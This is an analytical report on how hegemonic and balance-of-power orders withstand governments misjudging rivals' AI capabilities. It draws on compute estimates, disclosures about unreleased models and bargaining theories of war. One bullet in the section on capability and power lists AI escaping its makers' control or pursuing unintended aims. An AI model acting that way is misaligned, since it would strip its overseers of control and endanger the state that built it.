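# How Hegemony and Balance of Power Withstand Misjudged AI Capabilities

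## The two orders and the kinds of misjudgement

Hegemony and the balance of power are the two classic accounts of how independent states, with no government above them, can avoid fighting one another. Under hegemony, one state is so strong that the others do not try to resist it. Under a balance of power, several states are each strong enough to keep the others from dominating. Scholars and statesmen developed both ideas when military power meant armies, fleets and, later, nuclear missiles, most of which a rival could find and count. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) "escapes easy counting" and that present assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently wrong. Governments competing over AI must still use such assessments to decide how fast to build, when to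 give way and, at the extreme, whether to attack. This report compares how likely each order is to end in war or surrender when the assessments are wrong.

### Dominance and balance

Writers on international politics disagree over whether a hegemon leads other states with their consent or simply dominates them. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, traces the modern use of "hegemony" to the historian George Grote in 1849 and its popularity to the years after 1960. *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity* explains that scholars of the world economy in the 1970s meant leadership by a state that took the lead in creating and maintaining the rules of the international system. Domination is the more useful sense for studying misjudged capabilities, because a state can write the rules of trade for half the world and still be unsure of winning a war. In this report, a hegemonic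 order is one in which one state is so much stronger than the rest that none can balance it. Unlike in an empire, other countries keep their governments and armies, and have to decide each time whether defying the hegemon is worth the trouble.

It is harder to tell whether such an order exists than to define one. In 2023 the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth placed the United States safely above China and far above every other country. A reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that the United States was the strongest state. But it used Brooks and Wohlforth's preferred indicators to argue that the world was no longer unipolar, meaning that it no longer had a single great power. Governments, like these experts, can draw opposite conclusions from the same figures.

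A balance-of-power order is one in which two or more states can each prevent the others from dominating. A state can maintain the balance by building weapons, called internal balancing, or by finding allies, called external balancing. Both deter a would-be conqueror by making it expect to lose. The number of great powers also matters, because when there are more than two, each must guess what the others might do together as well as watch them individually. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, uses the standard term, polarity, for the number and relative strength of the states in the top military rank. A bipolar system has two such states and a multipolar system has three or more.

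Mutual deterrence is restraint that rests on each side's ability to inflict unacceptable damage on the other. A deterred government may be sure it would win a war and still not attack, because it would lose its cities. Mutual deterrence therefore doesn't require equal forces, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1958. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) records that Schelling located mutual deterrence in "the stability of the balance", and called the balance stable when either side could destroy the other whether it struck first or second. Political scientists have since disagreed about whether nuclear deterrence replaced the older balance of power or added a second equilibrium to it. On either view, mutual deterrence belongs with the balance-of-power order, because great powers that can retaliate can refuse another state's rule.

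The two orders can overlap in borderline cases. One state may outclass all others in wealth and conventional arms while a much weaker rival keeps enough nuclear weapons to deter any attempt to conquer it. The weaker state may still be unable to stop the stronger one from dominating the rest.

### What AI adds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how well it must perform. Rendall and colleagues require performance at least equal to that of the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of US-China rivalry from the Washington security think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Two governments could therefore test the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. AGI matters to the balance between states because a country that had it could use it for nearly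 everything that makes a country powerful, including AI research.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at those tasks, perhaps by as much as humans exceed frogs or fieldmice, as Rendall and colleagues suggest. It matters for rivalry because it might arrive quickly. If AI systems improve their successors, and those improve theirs, a small lead could become enormous before anyone had time to respond. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion and dispute whether it will happen.

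A state has a decisive strategic advantage when it can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. This is the most complete form of hegemony, and the prospect of a rival reaching it gives other states a powerful motive to attack early. Rendall and colleagues think that a government might risk nuclear war to prevent it, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Better AI would not confer such an advantage by itself. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail to. A government can therefore misjudge both how good a rival's AI is and how much the rival can gain from it.

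The remaining concept, a secure second strike, comes from nuclear strategy and means nuclear forces able to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Albert Wohlstetter's RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* warned in the late 1950s that the nuclear balance was precarious, because an attacker might destroy the other side's bombers before they left the ground. Most people at the time supposed that the bomb had made aggression irrational. If a country's forces can survive a first strike, a rival's progress in AI does not reduce the damage they could do in return, unless AI makes it possible to find the submarines or shoot down the missiles.

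### The kinds of error

The simplest error is to misread the available evidence and wrongly estimate a rival's present strength. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, lists many examples from the two world wars. Every participant in the First World War expected it to be short, and before the Second, few people thought the German blitzkrieg would defeat France.

A capability jump is a rise in a state's AI capability too fast for rivals to adjust to. Rivals may then have an accurate estimate of the state's capability today but a worthless forecast for next year. Hidden progress is AI development that rivals cannot observe or cannot interpret. A laboratory may keep its best system secret, or foreign analysts may see the system but not understand what it can do. CNAS allows that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case no government could say exactly when the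 balance changed. A jump inside a secret laboratory would combine both problems and make the estimate and the forecast wrong.

Governments can also misjudge their own capabilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that an adversary's hackers had already compromised its systems. When the outcome depends on the gap between two states' capabilities, overrating oneself does the same damage as underrating the rival.

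The leader is the state with the better AI, and the challenger is the state behind it. Either can overestimate or underestimate AI capabilities, and "overestimating" a jump or a secret programme includes believing in one that does not exist. Invented cases illustrate the differences.

| | Leader overestimates challenger | Leader underestimates challenger | Challenger overestimates leader | Challenger underestimates leader |
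|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present strength** | Eighteen months ahead, the leader thinks it has fallen behind and drops its safety tests to catch up. | The leader sends an ultimatum to a state it thinks helpless. Cyberattacks then close the leader's own ports. | The challenger gives up an island in the face of a threat that the leader could not have carried out. | The challenger thinks the two are level, seizes the island and loses the war. |
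| **Capability jump** | The leader bombs a new data centre to prevent a breakthrough that was never coming. | The leader counts on a two-year lead, which one discovery wipes out in ten weeks. | The challenger attacks at once, expecting a leap in the leader's AI that does not happen. | The challenger thinks it still has years to catch up and has only months. |
| **Hidden progress** | The leader raids a secret laboratory that turns out to be a warehouse. | The leader misses a real laboratory and learns of it in the middle of a crisis. | The challenger takes the leader's silence for a secret weapon and concedes. | The challenger judges the leader by its published models and provokes a state with far better ones. |

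A government that overestimates a rival may become frightened and yield to a bluff. It may also launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger, or a pre-emptive attack in response to a strike it believes is imminent. Underestimating a rival makes a government bolder. The most dangerous state of mind combines fear and boldness. Jervis thinks a country is especially likely to strike when it believes that it can win now, that diplomacy offers little, and that its military position is getting worse. These beliefs are logically independent, but Jervis suspects that they reinforce each other, with leaders who dread the future persuading themselves that they can win now because they would otherwise have no way out.

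A leader can wrongly think it is behind. The United States spent much of the 1950s worrying about a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Neither was real, and as Colby and Gerson relate, the United States ended the decade as the superior nuclear power.

Some errors keep the peace, at least for a while. A challenger that thinks it has years to spare has no reason to attack now. Rendall and colleagues similarly observe that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would leave them less alert to the dangers of AI but also less inclined to start a preventive war over it. The trouble may come when the challenger discovers its error, because if it suddenly learns that it has only months, it has a much stronger motive to attack.

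### Margin for error

Governments cannot avoid all of these mistakes, so an order must be able to withstand some of them. Jervis recommends policies that "will not fail disastrously even if they are based on incorrect assumptions". He was writing about misread intentions, but the advice suits misread capabilities equally well. Schelling's idea of stability is similar. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, he recalls borrowing the term from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. Here the disturbance is a bad estimate. But "stability" alone is a poor standard. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, strategists never settled on a clear definition of it.

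A narrower measure is the margin for error, which is how wrong an estimate can be before the order produces war or successful coercion. Suppose the leader is 36 months ahead, and the challenger would risk a war only if it thought the gap was smaller than 6 months. The challenger would have to underestimate the lead by more than 30 months before it attacked. If the true lead were 9 months, an error of just over 3 months would be enough. The margin also depends on who is mistaken. A nervous leader might attack if it concluded that its 36-month lead had shrunk by half, which would take an error of only 18 months. An order therefore has a separate margin for each kind of mistake, and a wide margin for one does not make up for a narrow margin for another.

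The measure does not depend on how well a government reasoned, because an order that survives only careless mistakes is not very robust. Jervis distinguishes judging a perception by its outcome from judging it by the process that led to it, and notes that good analysis can produce a false answer. The measure also excludes wars that do not depend on a mistake. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army estimated only an even chance of winning, because its leaders saw their military position deteriorating and hoped to gain influence over their neighbours. Better intelligence about Russia might not have changed their decision.

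An order can be robust to misjudgement without being just. If a hegemon takes what it wants from neighbours who correctly judge themselves too weak to resist, the coercion makes the order less just, but no one has misjudged anything and the order's margin for error is unchanged. Assessing robustness alone therefore makes hegemony look better than it would to a reader who cares about more than avoiding miscalculation. Robustness also doesn't make an order likely to arise. Hegemony might be very safe once established but very dangerous to establish, because a state gaining an overwhelming lead must first pass through a period when its lead is small.

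Scholars disagreed long before AI about which order better prevents war, and *The Balance of Power Paradox* sets out both positions. One is that would-be hegemons hold back because they expect other states to form a coalition against them. The other is that a preponderance of power keeps the peace, because the weak dare not fight and the strong get their way without fighting. Both arguments assume that states foresee the consequences of fighting. A coalition does not restrain an aggressor that fails to expect it, and Jervis observes that leading powers often underestimate how strongly others will resist them. Monteiro (2014) argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that American preponderance could last a long time and would still bring frequent conflict, so a state with a wide lead may keep its position without securing peace.

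A hegemonic order and a deterrent order would protect against misjudgement in different ways. Under hegemony, the leader would be so far ahead that a challenger could misjudge its capabilities badly and still see that it would lose. This is the hope behind proposals for AI primacy. A deterrent order would rely instead on the destruction that war would cause. If fighting would destroy both countries, a government has the same reason not to fight whether it puts its chance of winning at 30 per cent or 70 per cent. The familiar deterrent is nuclear retaliation, and some strategists would add a threat to sabotage any project that seemed close to AI dominance.

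AI affects these protections differently. An AI lead consists of the capabilities that governments misjudge, so a jump by the challenger shrinks the lead directly, and hidden progress shrinks it without the leader noticing. The damage from a nuclear war depends on warheads, submarines and cities, so misjudging a rival's AI doesn't change it until AI starts to affect whether retaliation would succeed. Even then, the estimate that matters is whether the retaliatory forces would survive, because a mistake about a few submarines could start a nuclear war. A government could be wrong by years about the other side's best model without suffering any harm.

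## What states can and cannot know about a rival's AI

A government can photograph a rival's data centres, estimate how much computation went into a model, guess at the quality of the algorithms and test whatever the rival has released. It still has to guess what the rival has kept back and how much power its AI confers. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from researchers who use public information. Intelligence services also have agents and intercepted messages, so they may do better, though a Chinese model seems to have surprised them too in January 2025.

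### Chips and electricity

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that fill large buildings and give off a lot of heat, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, used this heat to estimate how much power the computers could draw at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified each building's cooling units in commercial satellite images and based the power estimate on how much heat the units could remove. Buildings in the northern zone had so few cooling towers that they probably held no powerful AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for a combined 286 megawatts. Water vapour above the towers and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested which buildings were running.

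Cottier and Bye could not tell from Horinger's cooling towers which chips the site used, so they worked from estimates of Huawei's sales. Allowing four months between sale and installation, they estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the unit analysts usually use for such totals, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest site in the world is Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7 per cent of its capacity on the central estimate and about 12 per cent at the top of the range, so even a large error would not change which site is bigger.

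Data centres also take a long time to build, which gives a rival plenty of notice if it keeps looking. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the land clearing to October 2023 and shows the first building running by June 2025. The next building under construction will probably open in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* shows that the record for the biggest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old figure would now be less than a third of the current record. The record in August 2024 was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which puts Horinger roughly two years behind.

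Estimates of total chip production vary more. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of more than 200 to 1. The two estimates may not compare the same years, but both put Huawei far behind.

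Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Importing finished chips could help China sooner. CFR estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

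Remote access is harder to track, because satellite images can show a data centre but not the customers who rent its chips over the internet. A company in Shanghai can train a model in another country without importing any chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. A count of the chips inside China would miss that hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. A country's total can also overstate what any one developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

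### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two ways to work it out when a developer does not report it. The better one is to count the operations from the model's design and its training data. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

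training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Outsiders can estimate the computation used to train a model from its size and the amount of training data. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. They can also estimate it from the hardware. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or half that at 20 per cent. Leading laboratories usually keep these details secret, so outsiders have to guess several of them at once.

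In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that guesses about its training compute had been too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had already told a writer in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" in the 2026 disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

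Anthropic's spending would have been a poor guide to the size of its training runs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A laboratory can use much of the computing it buys to serve customers and run experiments, so its spending can grow enormously while individual training runs stay modest.

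Rivals could test Claude to see how good it was, but if they overestimated the computation used to train it, they would underrate Anthropic's algorithms and conclude that nobody could build such a model without a gigantic data centre. A much smaller one may be enough. At 40 per cent of top speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may not run that efficiently, and Horinger is also used for other work, but a site with 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity could in principle handle a training run as large as those behind most of 2026's Claude models.

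This helps explain why the best public Chinese models are only months behind the American ones despite the wide hardware gap. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7+, a group of advanced economies that includes the United States, as dominant over China in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with it in AI models. A government would therefore think China hopelessly behind or nearly even depending on whether it looked only at chips or only at models.

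### Algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same chips. They can exist as a few pages of code or in a researcher's head, so satellites cannot photograph them. Rivals learn about them from published papers, people who change jobs, spies, or the finished model.

The best-known surprise came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and credited better algorithms among other things. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence had not warned them. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day.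 Some people then overestimated DeepSeek's efficiency because they mistook the cost of the final training run of R1's base model, which DeepSeek put at about $5.6 million, for the cost of the whole project. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Even figures from inside a laboratory can mislead. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then reward it for solving problems (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage, and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that laboratories use them to set common limits on development. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

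凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149. The gains from reasoning training did not take much extra compute at first. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. A spy who stole the loss figures, or an accurate total for training compute, could still have missed one of the main advances of the period.

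Each AI laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can therefore show whether each company is improving, but not which is ahead.

New methods can also speed up progress, so a good estimate of current capabilities can be a poor forecast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the group's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. An analyst who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted about half of the progress that followed.

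### Released and unreleased models

Governments can test a released model. If the developer also publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, governments can run the model on their own computers and examine it for as long as they like. Many leading Chinese models have published weights, which makes them easier to assess than their developers' secret work.

Anyone can test what a published model does, but the results don't show what hardware it was trained on or whether its makers could build the next one without foreign hardware. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible, and how close China is to training leading models entirely on its own hardware. The answer matters to any government that hopes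 to slow China down by withholding chips.

Unreleased models are much harder to judge. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news outlet Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and many employees doubted that the strongest models could ever be released safely. Outsiders already knew that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

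Anthropic confirmed part of this ten days later, when Kaplan's article included data on its unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) highlights three, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A foreign government that had tested Fable 5.2 thoroughly would have accurately estimated the capabilities of a model that was no longer Anthropic's best. It would have learned of the difference because Anthropic chose to publish it, and Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data.

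Spies might learn some of what a rival keeps secret about its AI, though perhaps more easily for one side than the other. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that security at Western laboratories was very lax, while Chinese ones were probably much harder to infiltrate. If that is still true, Beijing may know more about America's secret models than Washington knows about China's, even though America has the better AI.

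A laboratory's rate of improvement is even harder to judge, because its own managers may describe the same work differently. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that using AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports this remark alongside figures from the company's safety report. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

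Both statements could be true. AI might do a large share of the work while overall progress stays on its old trend, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder. Or the pace might have changed between the two statements. Outsiders cannot tell from the published figures which explanation is right, and the difference would matter greatly to a rival trying to judge whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. Outside evaluators would check the figures, which raises verification problems beyond those of estimating capability.

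### From capability to power

Even a government that knew exactly how good its rival's best model was could misjudge what the rival would gain from it. According to CNAS, AGI adds to national power only if it can carry out specific valuable tasks at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives. A model that designs excellent missiles adds little to a country that cannot build them, and even a very good automated analyst may not be worth having if human analysts are cheaper.

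CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could give one state more influence over the information that people see around the world.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could escape its makers' control or pursue aims they did not intend.
- It could have political effects at home and abroad, for example by weakening social cohesion.

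The fourth and fifth could each weaken the country that built the system. A foreign analyst could not tell from a higher score on a mathematics or programming test which effects would dominate, or even whether the model could do an ordinary job. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised a trial of six models on tasks from the group's own office. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. This is one small organisation's experience, and the models may be far better at other work.

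A country's AI capability depends on how many copies of a model it can run, as well as how good the model is. The number of copies depends on the developer's hardware, but counting chips can mislead here too. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from memory and the connections between chips, which the raw figure leaves out. China may have models as good as America's but be able to run far fewer copies of them.

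A country with a slightly worse model may have advantages elsewhere. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, while the G7+ dominates digital applications and services. A country that makes most of the world's robots and sensors might get more from its model than a rival gets from a better one. No benchmark measures this, and there is no agreed way to add up a lead in software and a lead in factories.

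The estimate is harder still because a state that could build AGI may not be trying to. CNAS finds that AGI is rising up Beijing's list of priorities but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as the overriding goal. An American official who assumed that China shared Silicon Valley's ambitions might mistake a new data centre meant to run factories and shops for part of a bid for superintelligence.

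### Which errors are likely to be large

Errors in estimates of big data centres are probably small compared with the differences between countries. The sites are visible and take years to build, and analysts can work out their power supply from several independent clues. An analyst might be wrong by a factor of two about the chips inside and still rank the largest sites correctly. National totals are less reliable because some chips are rented or smuggled, and estimates of individual training runs are less reliable still, as Anthropic's disclosure showed.

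Misjudging a rival's algorithms can produce much larger errors, partly because algorithms multiply the effect of the hardware. Researchers often combine the two as "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If an analyst is wrong by a factor of 2 about the hardware and a factor of 10 about the algorithms, the estimate of effective compute could be wrong by a factor of 20. Even if satellite images removed the hardware error, the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of 10, which is most of the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2.

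Governments can also make large errors about unreleased models, because they may not know that their information is out of date. How much power AI gives a state is probably the least certain of all. A state can correct its estimate of a rival's model when the rival publishes it, as Washington did with R1, but it may not discover that it misjudged what the model can do in a war until it is at war.

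## Disagreements about strength between equals and between unequals

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If both governments expect the same side to win, the weaker one has good reason to give way. War is more likely when each expects to win. Political scientists call this mutual optimism: the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one estimate is wrong. Blainey thought a preponderance of power was safer than an even balance, and a wide gap is harder to disagree about. Governments can disagree a great deal about the strength that algorithms and unreleased models provide, so it matters whether Blainey was right.

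### When no split satisfies both sides

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that knew how a war would end would both be better off agreeing to the same result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. Either can choose war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each player is certain of winning, war looks worth $80 to both, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

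The general version needs only a little algebra. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1. State A believes it would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost it a. It will accept any share of at least p − a. State B believes it would win with probability q at a cost of b, so it will accept any share of at least q − b. A peaceful split cannot satisfy both if their minimum shares add up to more than the whole:

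(p − a) + (q − b) > 1

Rearranging gives the condition for war:

p + q − 1 > a + b

The left side is the excess optimism, and the right side is the combined cost of war. When the two governments agree about their chances, p and q add up to 1 and the excess is zero. Because war always costs something, some split is then better for both than fighting. The excess can never be greater than 1, because neither p nor q can exceed 1, so optimism about victory cannot cause a war whose combined cost is greater than the value of the whole prize.

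Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the prize, so a war over a worthless island has a high cost even if few people die, while a terrible war for national survival may have a low one. A government that expected its rival's AI project to end in a decisive strategic advantage would have so much at stake that the same number of deaths would count for less, and a smaller disagreement about strength could lead to war. The model assumes that the states can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling. Fearon thinks both assumptions are reasonable, the first because governments can usually trade one issue for another or pay each other.

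In 1904, Japan's leaders gave themselves an even chance of defeating Russia. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders and most European observers thought Russia would almost certainly win. If "almost certainly" meant 90 per cent, the excess optimism was 0.4. The Tsar's government did not want a war in Asia, but it refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan was too weak to attack Russia. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, and it also knew how much its own largely untested army had improved over the previous decade. If Russia had had better intelligence, the two sides could have reached a settlement.

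The Japanese could in principle have told the Russians how good their army was. Fearon argues that governments often cannot correct each other's mistakes, because they benefit from exaggerating their strength in negotiations and hiding their plans in case of war. Their rivals know this and discount what they say. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government may have to do something that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which can start the war it hoped to prevent.

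A state can sometimes reveal the truth about its strength without weakening itself. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, recalls that Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations in 1887. The treaty was no less useful to Germany after the Russians had read it. But a method of breaking into a rival's computers might become worthless once the rival saw it, because the rival's engineers could fix the vulnerability. A state whose strength lay in such methods would find it harder than Bismarck did to prove its strength without losing it.

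Secrets are only one reason states disagree about their relative strength. Fearon notes that leaders may believe what they want to believe, and that analysts may disagree about the effect of new technology because war is complicated. Sharing every test result for an AI model would not settle an argument about what it would do in a war. Fighting might settle it, because states can manipulate their negotiating positions but not the outcome of a battle (Slantchev 2003, *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*).

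### The same mistake at different ratios

A hypothetical example shows why the balance of strength matters. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' total strength, so a state with 10 units of strength has a 10 in 11 chance of beating a state with 1 unit. Suppose also that each side underestimates the other's strength by half, and that the two sides' combined losses from war would equal 20% of the prize's value.

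| True ratio of strength | Stronger side's estimate of its chance | Weaker side's estimate of its chance | Excess optimism | Outcome | Each side must think the other has less than this share of its true strength before they fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | War | Two-thirds |
| 10 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.12 | Peace | One-third |
| 100 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.015 | Peace | One twenty-fifth |

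Only the equally matched states fight. When one side is ten times as strong as the other, the weaker side puts its chance of winning at 17 per cent, nearly double the true 9 per cent, but both governments still know who would probably win. With these costs and errors, war becomes avoidable once one side is about 4.8 times as strong as the other.

The last column shows the margin for error. Two equals will fight if each thinks the other has less than two-thirds of its true strength, and intelligence services could easily be that wrong about a rival's AI. If one state is a hundred times as strong as the other, each would have to think the other had less than a twenty-fifth of its true strength. The weaker state would have to believe its opponent was less than four times as strong as itself.

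At ten to one, most of the remaining danger comes from the weaker state. Its mistake adds about 0.08 to the excess optimism, while the stronger state's mistake adds about 0.04, because the stronger state is already close to certain of winning and has little room to become more confident. Between equals, the two mistakes matter equally, and both are needed to prevent a settlement. If only one state underestimates the other by half, the excess is 0.17 and they can still settle.

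These results assume that errors are proportional to strength. A challenger might instead believe it had found an attack with a one-in-four chance of shutting down the hegemon's defences, however large the hegemon was. A hegemon with a hundred times the challenger's strength would put its own chance of winning at 99 per cent. The two estimates would add up to 1.24, and the excess of 0.24 would be more than the cost of war, so the hundredfold lead would not keep the peace. The illustration also assumes that every war has the same cost. If the combined cost fell to 0.01 of the prize, even the most unequal pair would be too optimistic to settle.

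The formula for winning matters just as much. It assumes that a little more strength improves the odds only a little. But with AI, a small edge might decide the whole war if one side's software could find every hole in the other's defences slightly faster than the other side could repair them. In the extreme case, the state with the better AI always wins. Two equals that underestimated each other by even 1 per cent would then both be certain of victory. Their excess optimism would be 1, and only a war that cost as much as the prize would deter them.

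However, a wide lead would be safer if a small edge were decisive. Suppose the leader's AI is three times as good as the challenger's, but the challenger thinks it is only one and a half times as good. The challenger still knows that it is behind, so if the better AI always wins, it expects to lose and has no reason to fight. Under the lottery formula, the same pair would have had an excess of 0.26 and gone to war. If the leader's AI were really only one and a half times as good, the same twofold error would convince the challenger that it was ahead. When a small edge is decisive, the risk of war therefore depends on whether the error is bigger than the lead.

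This would also change which states count as equals. A country with ten times its rival's ships, factories and soldiers but only slightly better AI would have an overwhelming lead by the older measures, but almost no margin for error if AI decided the war. The United States and China would be near the bottom of the table if judged by their chips and near the top if judged by their public models.

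### What happened to equal and unequal pairs

*Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) tests whether states of similar strength are more uncertain about each other. In its model, a challenger makes a demand and the defender either accepts it or fights. If the challenger knows the most the defender would concede, it demands exactly that and they avoid conflict, but if it has to guess, it may demand too much, and the defender then fights.

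No historical dataset records what each government privately knew, so Reed estimated it indirectly. Reed combined data on national capabilities with data on militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting, and took unexplained variation in conflict between pairs of states as a sign of private information. Reed found that these gaps in information were greatest as states approached equal strength, and that they made conflict more likely. The result fits the illustration well, but anything else missing from the data, such as a quarrel over a border, could also make conflict between equals harder to predict.

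Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, analyses two states that take turns proposing how to divide a territory, with either free to attack instead of continuing to bargain. He finds that the risk of war depends on the gap between what each state already has and what it could expect to gain by force. When the gap is small, neither side would gain enough from war to make fighting worthwhile. As the gap grows, the risk generally rises. Strength alone may be a poor guide to this risk, because a weak state is more likely to accept any given demand, but a strong rival that knows this will demand more.

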